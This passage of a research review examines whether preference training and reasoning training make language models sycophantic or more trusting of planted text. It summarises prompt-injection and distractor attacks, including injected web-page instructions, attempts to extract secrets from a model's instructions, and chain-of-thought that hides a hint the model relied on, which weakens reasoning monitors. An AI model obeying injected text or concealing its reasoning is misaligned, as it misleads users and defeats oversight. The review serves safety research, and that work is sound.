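Optimisation amplifies a gap in the reward but does not create it. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to comparisons in which a rater sees one agreeing answer, $y_1$, and one correction, $y_0$. For each such pair they take the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing answer, then average over pairs:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

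Here $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y_1$. A reward model that can reproduce the raters' choices exactly gives agreeing answers a higher average reward if and only if $B$ is positive. If the model can reproduce them only roughly, the same holds once $B$ is large enough to outweigh the error. In the parcel example, a reward gap of one unit corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer about 73% of the time.

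$B$ can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten corrections are ordinary, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to these 60% of the time. The tenth is so clear that 99% of raters prefer it to the agreeing answer. The average log-odds are then about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction, although raters choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. Clear corrections in the data can therefore offset a mild, widespread preference for agreement.

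Raters may reward agreement with a falsehood because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, in the second case, the bias should be worst when users rate answers to their own prompts, since the rater then always shares the user's misconception. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this conjecture, because ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, but it does not test it.

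### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they told a model to write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored the answers with several public reward models. The answers endorsing the belief scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. This share was slightly higher when the user objected to a first answer than when the user only suggested an answer.

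They then tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, which has a similar effect to training. As the model wrote more answers, the chosen answer became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had measured the gap on a different model's answers, so this result was not guaranteed. In a separate comparison, the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

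The same reward model can therefore make a model worse on some prompts and better on others. On most of these questions, it scored the correction higher. But we can't predict the overall effect of RLHF from these figures. Answers written on request may differ from those a model gives on its own, and the share of questions with a gap doesn't show how large the gaps are.

### A penalty for agreement

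The analysis also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract something from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}=r-\lambda A,\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the parcel example, $\lambda$ is 1 at any strength. The penalty cancels the extra unit of reward, so the model agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models no more sycophantic than the reference model, the corrected model stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. The correction does not reduce the original 20% rate of agreement.

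A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. Both versions need a detector that can identify during training whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. People often imply their beliefs rather than state them, which makes detection harder, and the model may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

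Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, so they have not shown that it would reduce sycophancy while keeping the benefits of preference training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a model wrote several answers and kept the best. That result supports the general idea, but the claim that the smallest correction preserves the most is still a mathematical result about ideal training.

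Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the problem lies in the form of the data. When raters compare two answers, they weigh accuracy, tone, detail and much else, and the right weights change with the situation, but their choice records almost none of this. Cheng argues that agreement with the user therefore remains in the data as a simple proxy for quality. The paper is a position paper without experiments.

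Cheng is right that more data of the same kind would not help. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and still find the bias, because the reward model has accurately learned what raters like. But their result also gives the condition under which preference training *reduces* sycophancy, and public reward models meet a version of that condition on most of the questions Shapira and colleagues tested. Changing who rates the answers, or which corrections they see, can change the sign of $B$. Cheng proposes asking people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. The agreement penalty is a rule of that kind, and it works when added to preference training.

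### What changes at each stage of training

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become clearly more sycophantic during that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three open models whose developers published a version after every training stage. Three tests measured how often the models abandon a correct answer when the user objects, take the user's side on matters of opinion, and give personal advice that is too protective of the user's self-image. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after the preference stage.

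| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On correct answers, the test closest to the concern about manipulation, it lowered sycophancy in two of the three models. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, fine-tuning on example answers. The largest increase after that came from RLVR, which followed the preference stage in OLMo 3 and raised agreement with users' opinions by another 11.7 points.

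Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Preference data and example answers had broadly similar average activations, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example answers. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were collections of example answers. But in all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the direction more than the rejected ones, as one would expect if the people or models choosing them favored agreement.

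This evidence weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. Other language models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had themselves gone through preference training, so the three models could have picked up a tendency to agree indirectly. The three models were also trained with direct preference optimization or a close relative of it, rather than RLHF itself. All three are small, and none learned from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as GPT-4o did.

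Yao and colleagues help to explain why earlier studies reached such different conclusions. They tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They measured the correct answer's lead over a wrong one before any suggestion, in log-odds, and separately measured how far a suggestion pushed the model towards the wrong answer. A count of changed answers mixes the two together, because an answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, a base model with a lead of 1 changes its answer under a push of 1.5, while its trained descendant with a lead of 4 keeps its answer under a push of 3, even though that push is twice as large.

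Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions. The trained models therefore often changed their answers less when the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, even though they did not give the suggestion less weight. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from six families and, according to Yao and colleagues, likewise found that tuning mainly makes models firmer.

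Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons and found that base models and their released descendants ranked the sources the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect also was not deference to a source, since merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

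When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" during a conversation, however, without giving a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, whether it had held them loosely or firmly. If the user named a wrong alternative instead, the trained versions switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Several gave up their most firmly held answers almost as readily as their least firmly held ones, which looks more like obedience to the user than a change of mind.

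Even here, the preference stage did not consistently make models give in more. Tülu 3 gave in most after fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization then made it give in less. In OLMo 2, giving in increased at every stage. Yao and colleagues also found that at least one model had each property one would want in a disagreement, such as keeping a firm answer when the user offers no argument. No model had all of them, but the researchers see no evident obstacle to combining them. If they are right, this kind of compliance results from particular training recipes, and models can be helpful without it.

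The studies' results for base models still conflict. Yang and colleagues found that their base models abandoned between 59% and 78% of correct answers, more than the same models did after later training. Their simulated user escalated from a plain objection to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues sent a single message. Base models also have no training in conversation, so small differences in format can matter a lot.

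### From the user to third parties

All of this concerns the user's own mistakes, whereas the planted rule in a scam email comes from someone else and the user has not endorsed it. A model could learn to go along with its user without becoming more trusting of strangers' emails.

The covariance formula applies to any behavior, including following a document. If raters reward answers that stick to the supplied text, preference training should make a model stick to it more closely, whether or not the text is true. InstructGPT became more faithful to supplied text. But Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap only for beliefs that users express, so it remains unknown how often reward models score an answer that follows a false document higher than one that questions it.

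Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested a broader set of seven misleading cues, only one of which was a user's suggestion. The others included irrelevant facts that point to a wrong answer, worked examples with wrong labels, and a made-up earlier answer from the model itself. In four of five model families, the base model changed a correct answer to the suggested wrong one between 0.2% and 4% as many times as its tuned version did. These figures compare counts, so they partly depend on how many questions each version first answered correctly. For OLMo 2, the share of correct answers that changed rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after fine-tuning on example answers, the largest change between any two training stages.

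So post-training can make a model more sensitive to cues that have nothing to do with pleasing the user. That fits the first premise better than the sycophancy results do, although the preference stage again came too late to be the main cause. The result also seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models were often easier to sway with a suggestion in the prompt than the models tuned from them. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain the difference.

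Gupta and colleagues also examined whether one general habit of trusting the context causes all these errors, and found that it mostly does not. The internal directions associated with different cues overlapped strongly in Qwen2.5 but barely more than expected by chance in Llama 3.1. Correcting for one cue reduced errors from other cues, but less than correcting for those cues directly. So a model's deference to users is at best a rough guide to how it will treat other text.

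Two studies test something closer to false documents. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of four open models. They took the questions each version had answered correctly and asked them again with a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. The table shows how often the paragraph misled each version on a set of general-knowledge questions when it was in the same message as the question.

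| Model | Base version misled (%) | Tuned version misled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8 | 54.6 |

The increases are large, but the prompt told the tuned models to choose an answer "based on the document". A model that is better at following instructions will therefore be misled more often. When the researchers added an instruction to use its own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o was misled 69% less often on these questions. The four open models hardly changed, so obedience to the prompt doesn't seem to fully explain the increases. The document was also placed in the user's turn, or in some versions the assistant's, which made it look like something the user had vouched for.

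The effect of such instructions persists in newer systems. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen systems, including commercial models and search agents, with misleading documents. The share of correct answers a system lost was 11 to 14 percentage points higher on average when it was told to put the documents first than when it was allowed to use what it already knew, so some of the deference comes from the developer's instruction.

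Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, directly compared the influence of users and documents by giving 27 models one-sentence claims attributed to one or the other. Post-training shifted the balance towards documents. The influence of users relative to documents, where 1 means equal influence, fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. This is surprising because preference training is supposed to make models defer to users in particular.

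The balance can shift toward documents even when their absolute influence falls. In the base version of Llama 3 70B, a correct claim from a document multiplied the odds of a right answer to common-sense questions by 10.6, and one from the user multiplied them by 12.9. After tuning, the figures were 8.1 and 7.0, so both sources had lost influence, the user more than the document. These figures measure how much correct claims help, and are weak evidence of how well models resist false ones. Worryingly, the models as a group kept a correct answer only 41% of the time when the user contradicted it, and 31% when a document did.

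Training can also make a model rely more on its own knowledge and less on the context. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, who found this effect when they fine-tuned models on questions the models could already answer. Engineers who build systems to answer from documents regard this as a fault, so they add training examples in which the document is right and contradicts what the model knows. This training teaches the model to accept text that conflicts with its knowledge, which is also what someone who plants a false document needs it to do.

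It therefore remains unproven that preference training makes models defer more to planted text. Yao and colleagues tested versions from before and after the preference stage on claims from third parties, such as a professor or a note on a desk, but these were single sentences in the user's message. Han and Li and their colleagues used claims attributed to documents, but compared only base models with finished ones, so they can't separate the effect of preference training from that of fine-tuning on example answers. None of these experiments tests a model before and after its preference stage on false tool results, injected instructions or planted decision rules. The stage-by-stage versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are public, so researchers could run the spam filter experiment on them without training anything new.

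## Whether training on reasoning makes models trust reasoning that is not their own

Reasoning training rewards a model for building on the steps already in its context. If a scam email contains an assessment of itself, a spam filter trained this way could build on that assessment without checking it.

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, attribute the danger to what RLVR leaves out. The reward depends only on the final answer, the training questions are sound, and the model writes the whole chain of thought itself. If two models behave identically except that one adopts false steps planted in its context and the other checks them, both earn the same reward, because training never includes a planted step. RLVR therefore doesn't directly teach a model when to distrust what it reads.

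This clean-context explanation shows why RLVR might leave an existing weakness in place, but not that RLVR makes it worse. To make it worse, training would have to reward models for trusting reasoning that is not their own.

RLVR can train a model to trust suggestions in its context when they are usually right. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, which was correct 75% of the time. As training went on, the model followed wrong suggestions more often, and its reasoning rarely mentioned them. This happened because copying the suggestion gives the correct answer 75% of the time, so a model that solves fewer than 75% of the problems unaided gets more reward by copying. The text of an ordinary mathematics problem is even more reliable, so training on such problems may teach a model to treat everything in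 the prompt as true.

Adding unreliable material to the training prompts does not automatically solve this. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models trained on noisy context often earned the reward without filtering out the noise. A model that was also rewarded for identifying the useful material was more accurate.

There is also a reason to expect RLVR to help. Although the questions in training are clean, the model makes mistakes in its chain of thought. It earns the reward if it notices and corrects a mistake, but usually not if it builds on it. R1-Zero learned to recheck its work in this way. Li and colleagues accept that RLVR produces some self-correction, but call it an incidental by-product.

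The disagreement is therefore about whether models that catch their own mistakes also catch mistakes that someone else has planted. Li and colleagues found that four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters almost never recovered from planted mistakes before any training against them. They took a correct solution by the model, replaced about a tenth of it with a plausible but misleading version, and had the model continue. But this doesn't show how the same models would have done before they learned to reason.

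### Recovering from a change of subject

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested whether 15 open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, could recover from a distraction inserted into their chain of thought. For questions a model could already answer, Li and Goyal kept the beginning of its correct chain of thought, added the first fifth of its reasoning about a different question, and let it continue. For example, the chain of thought might switch from a geometry problem to the opening of a solution about probability. The model recovers if it returns to the geometry problem and gets the right answer.

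For the main comparison, Li and Goyal used mathematics questions that all 15 models answered correctly in all eight attempts, so every model would have scored 100% without the interruption. With the interruption, the models averaged 74.9% on these questions and 59.1% on coding questions. The models differed greatly, as a selection of the mathematics results shows.

| Model | Average on mathematics benchmarks (%) | Recovery (%) |
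|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |

These results don't show that ability itself makes models fragile, even though AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark score of the 15 models and the second-worst recovery. Across all 15, the correlation between benchmark score and recovery in mathematics is only about −0.2, and it disappears without AM-Thinking-32B. For coding it is about −0.4, which is still weak evidence with 14 models. Skill at solving problems evidently doesn't protect a model, and other differences between the models matter more.

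The test also measures whether a model loses track of its task, which is slightly different from whether it trusts false reasoning, because the added text contains no false claim about the original question. Interruptions did the most damage at the very start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal left the first paragraph of the original reasoning in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60%. Restating the question adds no information, so most of the models seem to have failed more from losing track of the question than from trusting the added text.

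A companion test makes it harder to call these models too trusting. Li and Goyal gave ten of them the opening of a stronger model's reasoning on problems they could hardly ever solve alone. On the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten, none solved more than 9.2% even with this help. Some openings already contained the right answer, but the models often rejected it and went on to a wrong one. The same models that followed their own reasoning about the wrong question could therefore reject a stronger model's reasoning about the question they were asked.

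### Imitation and reinforcement learning can have opposite effects

The 15 models differ in their base models, data and training methods, so Li and Goyal also ran controlled experiments. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models to imitate solutions from one of three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students had similar benchmark scores, but those that imitated AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often. All the solutions were correct, so the students must have picked up the fragility from the way the teacher reasons, not from its errors.

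Li and Goyal then applied RLVR to the fragile students once further imitation no longer helped. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, while benchmark scores improved by only 5.4% to 7.6%. The students caught up completely with those of the other two teachers. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering from them.

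This study tests how models handle text planted in their chain of thought before and after RLVR, and the result is the opposite of what the argument implies. The evidence is limited, because the models were small and Li and Goyal chose them for their poor recovery, which left a lot of room for improvement.

*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the opposite effect. It tests OLMo 2 7B just before and just after its RLVR stage, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions with five kinds of irrelevant task inserted. RLVR raised accuracy on the original questions but increased the accuracy lost when a task was inserted. The paper calls this a trade-off and suggests that RLVR makes a model more persistent, including on tasks it should ignore. The comparison ties this side effect to the RLVR stage, but only for one training run.

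The two results may be compatible. Li and Goyal interrupted the model's own reasoning, where it has practice recovering from errors. The OLMo experiment inserted tasks into the input, which is nearly always relevant during RLVR. If this explanation is right, RLVR could make a model better at catching mistakes in its own reasoning but no better, or even worse, at rejecting misleading documents. Nobody has yet tested this by putting the same false reasoning in the model's own reasoning and in its input, before and after the same training stage.

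### Following a model through reinforcement learning

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. They studied vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. In one example, the model is asked where a cat is relative to a sofa. In one condition, the prompt includes a false caption that places the cat to the left of the sofa. In the false-reasoning condition, the researchers write the same claim into the start of the model's chain of thought and let the model finish. The image is unchanged, so the model always has the evidence it needs to reject the claim.

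The researchers applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it repeatedly during training. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and the format alone earned 0.1. They trained one version on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, and a second on the same questions plus 2,100 geometry problems. The third used the same data as the second, but with a caption or opening line of reasoning added to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Half of these additions were true and half were false.

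During training, accuracy rose both on the untouched questions and on those with false captions and false reasoning. By this measure, the model became better at coping with changes in context, although Zhao and colleagues write in their summary that fine-tuning can erode robustness to them. The versions trained without added captions still did far worse with a false caption than without one. Results also varied between repetitions of the same training, sometimes more than between the three sets of data, so small differences mean little.

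As training went on, however, the model's answers generally matched the conclusions of its reasoning less often, even on untouched questions. Another language model judged whether each answer matched, and its judgments agreed with the majority of human raters in 91.8% of 600 cases.

Such a mismatch can protect a model from planted reasoning. Zhao and colleagues give an example from SpaceR, one of five existing reasoning models they tested. The planted reasoning included the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture. SpaceR repeated the claim in its reasoning and concluded that the apples were at the top, but correctly gave "bottom right" as its final answer. Of the five models, those that best resisted false reasoning also most often gave answers that contradicted their own reasoning.

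The researchers also checked whether a model's initial confidence in the correct answer predicted which questions it would still get right. When a question on which SpaceR resisted the false reasoning is paired at random with one on which it gave in, there is a 94.5% chance that it was more confident about the first. For VLAA-Thinker the figure is 61.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. SpaceR seems to have settled on many answers from the image before the planted reasoning could affect them, while VLAA-Thinker seems to have depended more on the text.

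Reasoning training can therefore produce a model that ignores planted reasoning because its answers don't depend much on reasoning. This kind of robustness doesn't protect the model on problems it can solve only by working through them, and the written reasoning is useless as an explanation of the answer.

The same family of models looks less robust on a different task. Zhao and colleagues asked the models to draw a box around an object described in words, and misled them about which side of the picture it was on. The table shows how often each model drew an acceptable box without being misled, and how much of its average overlap with the correct box it lost when misled.

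| Model | Acceptable boxes, no manipulation (%) | Overlap lost to false caption (%) | Overlap lost to false reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting point) | 86.4 | 6 | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1 | 6 | 22 |
| SpaceR | 75.6 | 39 | 80 |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4 | 13 | 11 |
| Video-R1 | 49.7 | 52 | 19 |

Three of the four reasoning models were more sensitive to a false caption than the model they came from. They were also worse at drawing boxes when not misled, so their training may have damaged this skill in general. The fourth, VLAA-Thinker, kept the skill and was no easier to mislead with a caption. SpaceR was very resistant on multiple-choice questions, but false reasoning reduced its overlap by 80%, which shows that robustness on one task is a poor predictor of robustness on another.

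After training on misleading inputs, the model came close to its normal accuracy when given false captions, often by describing the picture afresh before answering. It improved less on false reasoning, although it had seen that equally often in training. The researchers speculate that models treat a caption as optional background but consistently continue a chain of thought once it has begun. This is some of the better evidence that text placed where a model's own reasoning would go influences the model especially strongly. But this could be true of all models that continue text, and the experiment doesn't show that RLVR caused it.

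Zhao and colleagues also tried to fix the mismatch between answers and reasoning by rewarding a correct answer only when the reasoning supported it. This kept the two in agreement, but combined with the misleading training inputs, it made training unstable, and the model sometimes collapsed into copying the caption. In one example, the model was asked what lay between some hummus and some chocolates, and the caption said celery sticks. The model trained with the extra reward repeated the caption's answer, while the version without it relied on the picture and correctly answered "carrot sticks". Copying a true caption is the easiest way to get an answer and reasoning that agree, so the new reward strengthened the incentive to trust captions.

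### Larger models and false context

*PHRBENCH* (2026) is a set of 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, each paired with one true piece of background and several false ones. The false versions contradict a scientific principle, misreport a condition of the problem or bring in an outdated theory. The researchers tested 18 models and collected ten answers to each prompt. They report that stronger models lose more accuracy when given false context, and call this a "strong-model trap".

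In their main example, Qwen2.5, accuracy with true background rises by 27.6 points from the 1.5B to the 72B version, and the loss from false background doubles from 4.0 to 8.0 points. But accuracy with false background also rises, from 20.6% to 44.2%. A comparison of several models shows that the larger model loses more points largely because its accuracy with true background is higher to begin with.

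| Model | True background (%) | False background (%) | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.2 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.0 | 43.8 | 2.2 | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.5 | 41.0 | 7.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.2 | 47.4 | 10.8 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2 | 31.9 | 2.3 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.4 | 40.9 | 7.5 | 15% |

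For Qwen2.5, the share of accuracy lost hardly changes with model size. In the other two families it grows with size, and Qwen3 32B is less accurate with false background than Qwen3 8B, so the larger models' greater loss is not just an artefact of the measure. GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy, falling from 61.6% to 44.7%, below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 48.3%.

Larger models were also more likely to identify and correct the false statement. The share of answers that did so rose from 7.6% to 26.5% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, and from 25.6% to 39.1% in Qwen3. Correcting the statement did not always lead to the right answer. The best model, Qwen3 235B, corrected the statement and reached the right answer 24.9% of the time, and 11 of the 18 models did so less than 10% of the time.

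These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models within a family differ mainly in size, and larger models have more knowledge as well as better reasoning. GPT-5.2, which had the largest loss, wrote hardly any visible reasoning, since its answers averaged only about 45 tokens. The results show that more capable models can remain easy to mislead, but they give little reason to think reasoning training is the cause.

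### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Planted reasoning is visible if the model repeats it, but a cue can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could be influenced by a bias in the prompt and write plausible explanations that didn't mention it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic planted hints in prompts for reasoning models. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

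This matters for the scam email's planted rule because Liu and colleagues, who made the original argument, want safeguards that monitor a model's reasoning. A monitor could catch a filter that writes "this email has no link, so it is legitimate", but would have much more trouble with one that uses the rule without mentioning it and justifies its answer by the email's polite tone.

More recent models may reveal more in their reasoning, but not in their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often models acknowledged a hint in each. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93.0% of its reasoning and 0.0% of its answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 97.8% and 5.3%. Someone who read the reasoning could therefore have spotted the hint in nearly every case, but a user who saw only the answer would have had almost no warning. Models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved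 breaking a rule, which matters because people often state their opinions in prompts.

Reasoning training does not seem to have created the problem, since a survey by Hu and colleagues concludes that reasoning models describe their reasons more faithfully than other models, though still imperfectly. But RLVR doesn't reliably fix the problem either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning before and after RLVR, and found no general increase. Many of the tasks could be solved without any reasoning, so the model could become more accurate while its written reasoning still had little effect on its answers. On tasks where this happened, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better.

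That finding undermines a simple version of the premise. If reasoning training taught models to rely on anything that looks like reasoning, they would also rely on their own, and often they don't. The premise is more plausible for hard problems, where a model cannot get the answer without its intermediate steps. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang et al., 2026) describes a related problem in ordinary conversations. A model asked to switch from one data-analysis method to another carried over an unsuitable setting from its earlier code, and omitting the earlier answer removed the error.

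### Models that trust their context too little

Reasoning models also make the opposite mistake and disregard what the prompt says. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In their version of Fibonacci's puzzle about a pair of rabbits that breeds every month, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model reasoned that this was too trivial to be the intended question, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another problem included a statement that it was *not* the classic Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but a model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

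The researchers wrote 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles of this kind and gave them to pairs of models with and without extended reasoning. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 67.7% with reasoning off and 37.2% with it on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 73.3% to 52.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's score barely changed, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did better than the ordinary model in its pair.

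With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B recognised the altered condition in 96% of its attempts, compared with 84% with reasoning off. But only 38% of the attempts that recognised it reached the right answer, compared with 74% with reasoning off. The failures came from reasoning the condition away after recognising it, not from careless reading. Telling the model that the problem contained no errors helped somewhat on the altered mathematics problems but did not eliminate this behaviour.

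Switching reasoning on and off doesn't change the model's weights, so the comparison shows an effect of reasoning while answering. It doesn't show which part of training is responsible, and Jang and colleagues say they have not identified one. The 80 puzzles also cover only ten basic ideas, all chosen because they would draw the model toward a famous solution.

Too much trust and too little trust could still have the same cause. RLVR rewards a model for matching an answer key. The background in a normal exam question is true, so accepting it helps the model match the key. A condition that makes a familiar problem absurdly easy may well be a mistake, so the familiar answer is a good guess at what the key contains. Both habits help in training but fail when someone has changed the text on purpose. On this account, the model judges text by how well it fits the kind of question it expects, and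 gives too little weight to where the text came from or whether it is true.

Some of the evidence fits. In *PHRBENCH*, models kept about 98% of their accuracy when given outdated scientific theories, which look odd in a modern question, while misreported conditions reduced accuracy the most. Li and Goyal's models followed reasoning in their own style even when it addressed the wrong question, and rejected relevant reasoning that was unfamiliar. When Zhao and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a picture of four bananas with a caption that said there were none, the model counted four in its reasoning. It then concluded that questions like this usually test whether a model accepts the stated premise, and answered zero.

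Each of these results has another possible explanation. A misreported condition affects the answer more directly than an old theory does, and Li and Goyal's guided problems were much harder than the ones they interrupted. A better test would train a model on problems with altered but valid conditions and see whether it also became better at rejecting false ones. Making a model more suspicious in general would not be enough, because a model that doubted everything would do better on *PHRBENCH*, where many questions require rejecting a surprising condition, but worse on the infertile rabbits problem, which requires accepting one.

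## Whether thinking for longer protects a model

In several experiments, attacks were much less successful when the model thought for longer. This is the best evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes models easier to mislead, because if it did, longer reasoning should help attackers. Researchers can run these experiments without training anything, since many models have a setting for how much they think before answering, and some allow thinking to be turned off.

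### More thinking with a clear rule to apply

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, different amounts of time to think. They did not train the models on examples of the attacks for these tasks (adversarial training). Most of the tests used mathematics problems, from simple addition to competition questions. Each prompt also contained a marked passage that the attacker controlled and the model was told to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, one more than the correct answer, or seven times the correct answer.

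Attackers could also increase their effort by filling the passage with more examples of the wrong behaviour. This raised their success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. Longer thinking also helped against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over up to 25 attempts. On nearly all tasks, it helped even when the attacker could feed the model numbers optimised to produce the wrong answer instead of words, which customers of a commercial model cannot do.

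A browsing test was closer to indirect prompt injection. The model had to answer a question using a web page to which the researchers had added instructions to output an unrelated word. With enough thinking, the attack's success rate reached zero in most settings.

More thinking also makes these models more accurate on ordinary problems, whereas many defences, as Zaremba and colleagues point out, reduce that accuracy. Thinking for longer takes more computing time, but within a single reasoning model, accuracy and robustness can improve together.

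Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same pattern in 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of thinking at between 100 and 16,000 tokens by making a model answer at once when it reached the limit and prompting it to continue when it tried to stop early. One of their 500 injection prompts tells the model to explain a paragraph about an American law against accounting fraud, and the paragraph ends with a question about what a book is mostly made of. The model should ignore that question.

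QwQ-32B ignored the injected request about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75% of the time with 16,000. It also kept secrets that users tried to extract from its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Part of these gains may arise because the model answers badly when it is interrupted after 100 tokens, which rarely happens in normal use. Comparing it with the same model answering without any thinking would have helped to rule this out.

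In both studies, the models had a clear rule to apply. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to their prompts, which told the models not to follow instructions in the data. More thinking gave the models more opportunity to notice and follow this rule. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that their results are also limited to cases with a clear rule. They list four requirements for a safe response: the model must separate the parts of its context, there must be a rule about what each part may do, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to the case at hand. Their experiments concern only the last requirement.

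A planted decision rule in a scam email makes the earlier steps harder, because the filter has to recognize that a sentence about links belongs to the email and not to its provider's policy. Liu and colleagues found that adding a warning to the prompt did little against such rules. Neither Zaremba and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested planted rules, so we don't know whether longer thinking would make such a warning more effective.

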